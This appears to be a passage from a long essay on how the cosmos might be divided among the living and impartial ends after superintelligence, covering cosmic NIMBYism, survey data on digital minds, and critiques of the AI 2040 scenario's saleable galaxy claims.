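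Chang's solution is to let people trade their rights. Ines could agree to fill her galaxy if Tom kept his empty, and both would be better off. But both would be tempted to cheat, because Ines would prefer both galaxies empty and Tom would prefer both full. The trade doesn't change the number of full galaxies, so the impartial side may not care whether it happens. It would care a great deal if Ines could veto settlement of either galaxy, because both would then stay empty.

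The paradox disappears if people care only about their own galaxies. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* discusses such restrictions on preferences, a standard way out of Sen's result. Supporters of the compromise make a similar assumption when they say that most people's wishes concern their own lives. Letting people describe the options differently, so that Ines sees a prison where Tom sees a city, helps less. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can still arise when they do.

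### Cosmic NIMBYs

Ines has no power over Tom's galaxy unless other people give it to her. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* argues that existing people may well take such power. Residents who oppose new housing face property developers and would-be buyers with some political influence, but in the cosmic case neither the builders nor the future inhabitants exist yet. The post also compares public support for preventing a catastrophe with support for a large future. Residents would fight to stop bulldozers from destroying their neighbourhood, but hardly anyone protests when one fails to double in size.

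People may also mistake self-interest for principle. Someone who doesn't want to live in a crowded, mediocre world may conclude that average welfare matters more than total welfare, which sounds nobler than a personal preference. The post suggests this may partly explain why so many people dislike the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one.

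Lukas Finnveden replies that a desire for material wealth gives people little reason to keep other galaxies empty, since the Milky Way alone could make everyone rich and the rest would be useful only millions of years from now. Finnveden thinks the remaining reason is closer to an aesthetic preference. It might come partly from discomfort at having far more than everyone else in a packed universe, and partly from dislike of the alternative, sharing until one has no more than the average inhabitant. The post's author largely accepts the point.

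If Finnveden is right, most people's objections are probably weak, which makes the objectors easier to outvote or compensate. But an aesthetic objection can cover far more of the cosmos than a material one. Someone who finds emptiness beautiful may care about every galaxy, while a fear of crowding should not extend beyond some distance from home.

The post also suggests that the problem might go away on its own, because a group that keeps expanding will eventually outnumber one that doesn't. If 1 per cent of a population grew 1 per cent a year faster than the rest, it would make up 99 per cent after about 920 years. An enforced ban on settlement would prevent this. Without one, people could change their minds later and lose only the few galaxies that had become unreachable by then.

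### What people say in surveys

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how people judge populations of different sizes. On average, participants thought it good to create a new happy person and bad to create a new unhappy one. The first judgment conflicts with the strict person-affecting view, which treats creating happy people as neutral. Participants also thought that a population needs more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall. They favoured both higher total welfare and higher average welfare, but gave more weight to the total when prompted to reflect.

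People who think adding a happy person is good have less reason to forbid others from doing so in a distant galaxy. Creating super-beneficiaries need not conflict with their preference for high average happiness either, since super-beneficiaries could be happier than any human and would then raise the average. But the experiments were about people, and participants might judge digital minds very differently.

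Opinion on space is harder to interpret. Pew Research Center (2023), in *Americans' Views of Space*, asked 10,329 American adults how much priority NASA should give to various tasks. Sending astronauts to the Moon was a top priority for 12 per cent and sending them to Mars for 11 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for watching for asteroids that could hit the Earth. This shows little enthusiasm for paying for settlement, but a person can think a Mars mission is a waste of taxes without wanting Mars to stay empty.

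Opposition to digital minds looks much stronger. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2023, with a total of 3,500 responses. In 2023, 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Opposition had grown since 2021. The surveys also found that 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, which is consistent with not wanting anyone to build it.

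If voters applied such a ban to every galaxy forever, it would remove nearly all the value of the cosmos on the total view. The survey is poor evidence that they would, because respondents were thinking about technology on Earth in the near future. Many may have feared for their own safety or worried that the AI would suffer, but neither worry is a good reason to forbid happy minds in a galaxy that no human will visit. AI has also changed a great deal since 2023, and opinion may have changed too.

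One commenter on the NIMBY post worries that campaigns to slow AI, even through a temporary ban, could establish lasting norms against the growth of digital populations. The post's author thinks the dangers of AI matter more, but agrees that campaigners should target the most advanced AI models rather than technology in general.

### Ignoring, buying out, voting and universal rules

Suppose a third of living people want everything outside the human reserve to stay empty, and the rest don't mind. The table shows what each side would get under different rules.

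| Rule | Objectors get | Open to impartial ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore external preferences | Nothing | 99.99% |
| Anyone may veto settlement | Everything they want | 0% |
| Majority vote | Nothing | 99.99% |
| Majority vote, if objectors grow to 51% | Everything they want | 0% |
| Objectors control a third of the galaxies | A third of the galaxies empty | About 67% |
| Sanctuaries | 1% of the galaxies empty | About 99% |
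| Universal ban on torture | No torture, but no wilderness | About 99.99% |

The impartial side can ignore the objectors without losing much only if they can't block the whole agreement. The objectors also may not change their minds. Forethought doubts that most people would follow superintelligent advice regardless of its conclusions. They might accept only advice that started from environmentalism, their religion or an overriding concern for biological humans, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

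The compromise itself makes it harder to win over objectors by offering them more resources. In the earlier example of satiable wants, a 0.01 per cent share leaves people 99 per cent satisfied, so all the other stars could add only about 1 per cent. Once people have their share, more stars can't compensate anyone who cares more than that about keeping the rest of the cosmos empty. The impartial side would do much better to offer the share itself in exchange for giving up the veto. Someone who expected nothing otherwise would then refuse only if the empty galaxies mattered to them almost as much as everything the share could give them. But this offer looks coercive if people need the share to live.

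Sanctuaries avoid the problem by giving objectors what they actually want. Preserving one per cent of the reachable galaxies, or about 200 million, may satisfy someone who wants wilderness to exist, but not someone who thinks settling any galaxy is a desecration. Even religious convictions can shift when the incentives are strong. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government, though this is better evidence that pressure can change convictions than that compensation can.

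Forethought warns that a majority vote could ban things the majority hardly cares about but a minority values enormously, and that people may vote to show loyalty to a group. One vote in 8.2 billion almost never changes the result, so a person can vote for an empty universe as a gesture without weighing what would be lost. Requiring a large majority for any ban beyond the reserve would reduce these risks but also make it harder to ban something terrible.

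A short list of universal rules could deal with the most serious objections. The scenario from AI Futures Project includes universal rights, and *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* strongly supports them, though it rejects the scenario's treatment of inequality. A ban on torture would reassure people who fear what might happen in distant galaxies, and most impartial views would also favour it. Its main drawbacks would be surveillance and lost freedom, for living people as well as digital minds. Forethought's nightwatchmen, the AI enforcers that would travel on every probe, would have to audit how people used their computers. Forethought admits that this conflicts with some ideas of privacy and self-determination, and suggests strict checks only for the gravest harms.

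The rules would need careful wording, because somebody would have to decide what counts as torture for minds unlike any that exist today, and a ban on all suffering would forbid nearly every life anyone has ever lived. Forethought suggests the nightwatchmen might add a prohibition if people everywhere voted for it, which would let a later majority extend a ban on torture into a ban on digital minds.

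Objectors might get more from a ban that expires. Forethought recommends making new global agreements explicitly temporary, and by Ord's figures, keeping every other galaxy empty for a century would put only about 300 of 20 billion galaxies out of reach. The impartial side could accept such a ban and lose almost nothing, provided that it lapsed unless a new agreement extended it.

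## Detailed proposals for dividing space among the living

Any lasting agreement about the cosmos has to specify who owns what. The most detailed proposal so far is in the epilogue to *AI 2040* and its supplement on governing space, which AI Futures Project lists under "speculative analysis". Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because talk of galaxy auctions might put off policymakers in Washington.

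The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen. The scheme is useful here mainly because writing down rules forces choices that the compromise leaves open.

### The rules in AI 2040

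*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* and readers of AI Futures Project's announcement describe the main rules and options:

- Everyone gets a claim to part of space. One reader puts its average value at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies.
- Owners may sell their claims, including for assets on Earth. The supplement considers making people wait before they sell, but calls even that somewhat paternalistic.
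- The claims could come in stages, with 10 per cent of resources released now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on.
- Another 10 per cent could go to people who behaved altruistically.
- Some universal rights apply everywhere, including bans on slavery and torture.

Releasing claims in stages lets people correct early mistakes, but galaxies could move out of reach before the later stages. If each date after the first century were ten times as far away as the one before, the eighth tenth of the claims would be released after 100 million years, when about 2 per cent of the galaxies would be out of reach on Ord's figures. The last tenth would be released after 10 billion years, when most of the galaxies would be out of reach. Probes could prevent this loss by settling galaxies before anyone owned them, but somebody would have to control the probes in the meantime.

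The reward for altruists is 2 billion galaxies. If one person in a hundred qualified, each would get about 24 galaxies on top of an ordinary share. The critic expects people to learn how to pass whatever test the judges set, and thinks most people who fear permanent inequality will try to get rich rather than be good and hope for a prize. If the judges picked real altruists, the reward might do more for impartial ends than any other rule in the scheme, though it would cover only a tenth of the cosmos.

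The universal rights are also unfinished. According to the supplement, advanced AI might need to reflect for some time before it could define torture or slavery precisely. A reader asks why the treaty delegates don't have their AI advisers work out what an ideal civilisation would look like, if the advisers are capable of that kind of philosophy. One author replies in AI Futures Project's discussion that people should mostly do this, and that the epilogue only illustrates what the answer might be. The author adds that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

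### Saleable claims and the Russian comparison

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects most strongly to letting people sell their claims to space. Because people can exchange these claims for assets on Earth, whoever is rich when superintelligence arrives can buy up other people's galaxies. The distribution of wealth in that decade would then last for ever and, the paper argues, determine how long people live.

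The critic compares this to the privatisation of Russian industry after the fall of the Soviet Union. Ordinary Russians started with equal shares in state companies, but most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

Expecting such an outcome could also do harm before anyone reaches another star. If people believe they will keep whatever they hold when superintelligence arrives, they have a reason to take reckless bets and to oppose safety measures that might delay their profits. The supplement describes a similar danger, that people who expect space to be divided by bargaining power will spend the crucial years competing for a stronger position. The critic thinks claims that can be sold would have the same effect.

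Whether the Russian pattern would repeat depends partly on the price of a galaxy. The world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion. If buyers spent all of that on 20 billion galaxies, the average price would be $25,000. If they spent only the roughly $260 trillion that people can readily invest, it would be $13,000. But if all the galaxies together sold for less than 1 per cent of the world's assets, or about $250 each, a later government might well declare the sale unfair and cancel it.

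These figures are in today's money and assume that every galaxy is like the Milky Way and that buyers expect their claims to last. The range matters because at $250 each, people who owned 1 per cent of the world's wealth could buy every galaxy, whereas at $25,000 they could buy only 1 per cent of them.

One reader of *AI 2040* doubts that many people would sell their part of the universe, because even mildly interested owners would want something for it, and there may not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority. This is plausible if owners hold out for a high price. But someone with satiable preferences who already has everything they want from one star loses almost nothing by selling a distant galaxy for $250. The same preferences that make the compromise easy would therefore let buyers acquire galaxies for little money.

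The sellers would not be desperate. In the scenario, Americans receive a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten. AI Futures Project expects the average person's real wealth to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. If galaxy prices grew as much, a galaxy would cost between $50,000 and $5 million, or between 11 days and about three years of the 2035 dividend. Sellers would also have AI advisers to tell them what their claims were worth. People would therefore sell more out of indifference than need. This would be less unfair than what happened in Russia, but it could concentrate ownership just as much.

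### Claims that nobody can sell

The critic's first remedy is to ban owners from transferring their claims in any way, including selling them, borrowing against them or leasing them for a thousand years. American law already has similar rules for Social Security benefits, most pension rights and some trusts, and it bans the sale of organs. One objection is that a ban would prevent trades that both sides want. The critic replies that we already accept such limits when people would be selling their own future, since nobody may sell themselves into slavery, even willingly.

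The comparison with slavery is strong for the resources that keep someone alive and much weaker for a galaxy they will never visit. The critic doubts that galaxies that can't be sold would go to waste, because almost everyone could find some use for one, even if they only mined it and sent the output to Earth. But nine tenths of reachable galaxies are too far away to send anything back, so their owners would have to leave Earth for good or find a use that didn't benefit them personally.

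A complete ban on transfers would also prevent the trades that make the compromise attractive. People who care about nearby places could not swap distant galaxies for a better position near home, and people with impartial values could not buy galaxies that their owners hardly wanted. An owner could still tell the probes to fill a galaxy with happy beings, but could not give the galaxy to someone who cared more about doing this well.

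A narrower rule would let each person trade everything except one star, which would avoid most of these problems. One star would support a human-scale mind for longer than almost anyone can imagine, so no one could be ruined by a foolish sale. No fixed minimum, including this one, would satisfy the critic, whose main concern is unequal lifespans.

### Leaving later shells unallocated

The second remedy is to divide only a small region now. The critic suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light years of Earth, then assigning each further 1,000-light-year-thick shell through "some future competition or civic process". If a rule turned out badly, people could change it before the next round.

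If stars are as dense throughout the first region as they are near the Sun, it would contain about 12 million stars, or one for every 680 people. Even that share could make everyone extremely rich.

The later rounds would need a different design. More than 2,000 nearly empty shells would lie between the Milky Way and Andromeda, the first large galaxy beyond it, and reaching the edge of the reachable universe would take about 16 million rounds. If nobody could settle a shell before its round, holding one round a year would take about 16 million years and lose roughly 0.25 per cent of the galaxies. Holding one a century would take 1.6 billion years and lose well over a fifth of them. Thicker shells would solve this, and the critic presents the idea as the result of a few minutes' thought.

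If most of space were left unallocated, people with impartial values could argue for their share of each later shell, an advantage that the critic doesn't discuss. If all of it were divided at the start, they would have to ask billions of owners for space. But nothing in the proposal guarantees them a share, and the voters in later rounds would include everyone who had grown used to the idea that space belongs to the living.

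### An income instead of a galaxy

All these schemes give people property in space. A government could instead guarantee everyone an income and leave ownership to be settled separately. If every $10,000 of yearly spending takes 2.4 kilowatts, as assumed earlier, an annual income of $1.6 million would take 384 kilowatts. Providing that income to all 8.2 billion people would use less than a hundred-billionth of the Sun's output.

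Such an income would provide much of the wide sharing and low-sacrifice generosity that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn call for, neither of which requires anyone to own a galaxy. A secure income might also reduce the temptation to race, since people who know they will be comfortable have less reason to grab what they can beforehand.

However, people who live on a dividend depend on what the government decides to keep providing, whereas owning a star would give them their own source of energy, at least if others respected the claim. An income also leaves the rest of the cosmos to whoever gets there. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a future in which the poor live well on such support while a few immortal trillionaires control most of the universe. It quotes a comparison of this future to a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, where everyone lives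 well from a resource that needs no human work.

People disagree about whether governments would go further and redistribute the wealth itself. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that redistribution may decrease. The critic of *AI 2040* also accepts that large-scale redistribution is politically unrealistic, so both of the critic's remedies try to avoid the need for it. But a reader of *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that opinion could change quickly. People now defend inequality as a reward for hard work or talent, and some oppose high taxes because they hope to be rich one day. The reader argues that neither reason would apply if AI did all the work. The reader may be right about what voters would want, but voters may have less influence by then.

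### Dividing everything or reserving a share

The table compares what several schemes give each living person with what they promise to impartial ends.

| Scheme | Each person's part | Promised to impartial ends |
|---|---|---|
| Equal claims to everything | 2.4 galaxies | Nothing |
| The first 1,000 light years, divided equally | One 680th of a star | Nothing, though later rounds might provide something |
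| An income of $1.6 million a year | 384 kilowatts | Nothing |
| Policy C | 24 million stars | 99.99% |
| Equal claims to everything, with a 99.99% tax | 24 million stars | 99.99% |

The first row and policy C both make everyone alive extremely rich, but they treat the rest of the universe in opposite ways. If the living own everything, impartial ends get only what owners choose to give. If one owner in ten gave away everything beyond a single star, those ends would get about 10 per cent of the cosmos. Letting owners sell might raise or lower this figure, depending on how many buyers were altruists. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that most would not be.

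One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that it is wise to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, because a great deal of possible value would be lost even if bans on torture and slavery prevented the worst outcomes. Another replies that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values win, and that religious toleration has worked better than most other arrangements. The second reader also doubts that a dogmatic colony would stay the same for more than a few thousand years.

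A third reader points out that AI could prevent that change. Believers might ask their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and the practice could spread as people competed to show their loyalty. The universal rights might include a rule against people binding themselves permanently without understanding what they were giving up. But this protects the owners more than impartial ends, since someone could fully understand the choice and still keep a galaxy for worship.

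The first reader asks why anyone should promise the living the whole universe at all. Promising them some share may be necessary to make an agreement politically possible, but the reader would be surprised if that share had to be 100 per cent. Almost all of it would be wasted on people with satiable preferences.

As the last row of the table shows, a tax could turn a complete division into the compromise. Forethought thinks taxation might be the best way to fund public goods on a galactic scale, including resources set aside for impartial moral purposes. The nightwatchmen on each probe could collect the tax. But people who own 2.4 galaxies each would probably resist a 99.99 per cent tax far more than they would have resisted getting 24 million stars in the first place. It would be much easier to set aside the impartial share before handing out the claims.

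### Whether the claims would last

Adding new people could undermine any equal division of space. A reader of *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* notes that people could exploit later rounds of distribution by cloning themselves. If one person and their copies doubled in number every year, they would outnumber everyone alive today after 33 years and could claim most of the space in the next round, even if it came only a century after the first.

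The critic replies that a person and their clones could count as one claimant, and that forcing other offspring to share their parent's aims would violate the universal rights. Counting clones as one claimant works well for recent copies, but a copy who has lived separately for 500 years has a good argument for being a different person. If the law gives such copies their own claims, patient people can still gain extra claims by copying themselves early. If it never does, some people will permanently share a single claim with thousands of others.

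Giving claims only to people alive at the start would prevent dilution, but everyone born later would own nothing unless someone gave them a claim. A ban on transfers would make this worse, because parents could not pass on a single star. The critic's two remedies therefore have to be combined, because if claims can't be transferred, some later shells have to be available for people who don't exist yet.

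AI systems may also have claims to a share. A co-author of *AI 2040* says in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement that humans should reward AIs that cooperate, whether or not they are fully aligned with human values. The scenario involves billions of AIs working on alignment research. If 8 billion of them counted as people, an equal division would give them about half of everything. Smaller rewards would be easier to fit in, but would raise the question of why a human who did nothing got more than these AIs.

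Another threat is that the rich will use their wealth to take what the poor have left. A reader of the critique argues that property gives its owners power, and that beyond some level of inequality the rich can buy laws that make them richer. The critic agrees that this could happen but claims only that permanent inequality would be bad even if everyone's rights survived.

Very long lives would strengthen the effect. If one person's wealth grows by 1 percentage point a year more than another's, the gap is less than threefold after a century, but about 21,000-fold after a thousand years. *Dos Capital*, a commentary on an argument by Patel and Trammell, says inequality can grow without limit in this way only if governments redistribute little, they respect property at any scale, and people keep investing sensibly in a world where AI is much cleverer than they are. A person who owns a galaxy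 but can't understand what their AI adviser does with it may not effectively control it.

If governments received the claims instead, a country with a sixth of the world's population would get more than 3 billion galaxies. If that country were a dictatorship, its ruler might govern them indefinitely. Individual claims offer some protection against this, but only if people can leave and take their claims with them. One reader of *AI 2040* suggests enforcing a right to leave any settlement.

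All these schemes assume that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence. *On owning galaxies* rejects that assumption and attributes it to "a huge lack of imagination".

A reply to *On owning galaxies* agrees that it isn't obvious property will survive, but defends its survival as one scenario among many. If AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything. If AI cares about what is morally best, it might redistribute all wealth, but the reply says such a system would be very hard to achieve and that companies aren't trying to build one. There is also a strong possibility that AI will follow its developer's written instructions as the developer intended them. Property might then survive because those instructions, or the laws they tell the AI to obey, protect it. A person who wanted a secure share would need both a legal title and influence over the instructions.

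Doubts about whether a claim will last affect people with satiable and linear preferences differently. A buyer with linear preferences who thought a claim had a 1 per cent chance of lasting would pay $250 for a galaxy that would otherwise be worth $25,000. For someone with satiable preferences, the chance of keeping anything matters far more than the amount. In the earlier example, where a 0.01 per cent share leaves people 99 per cent satisfied, someone with an even chance of keeping 2.4 galaxies should trade it for a 51 per cent chance of keeping 24 million stars.
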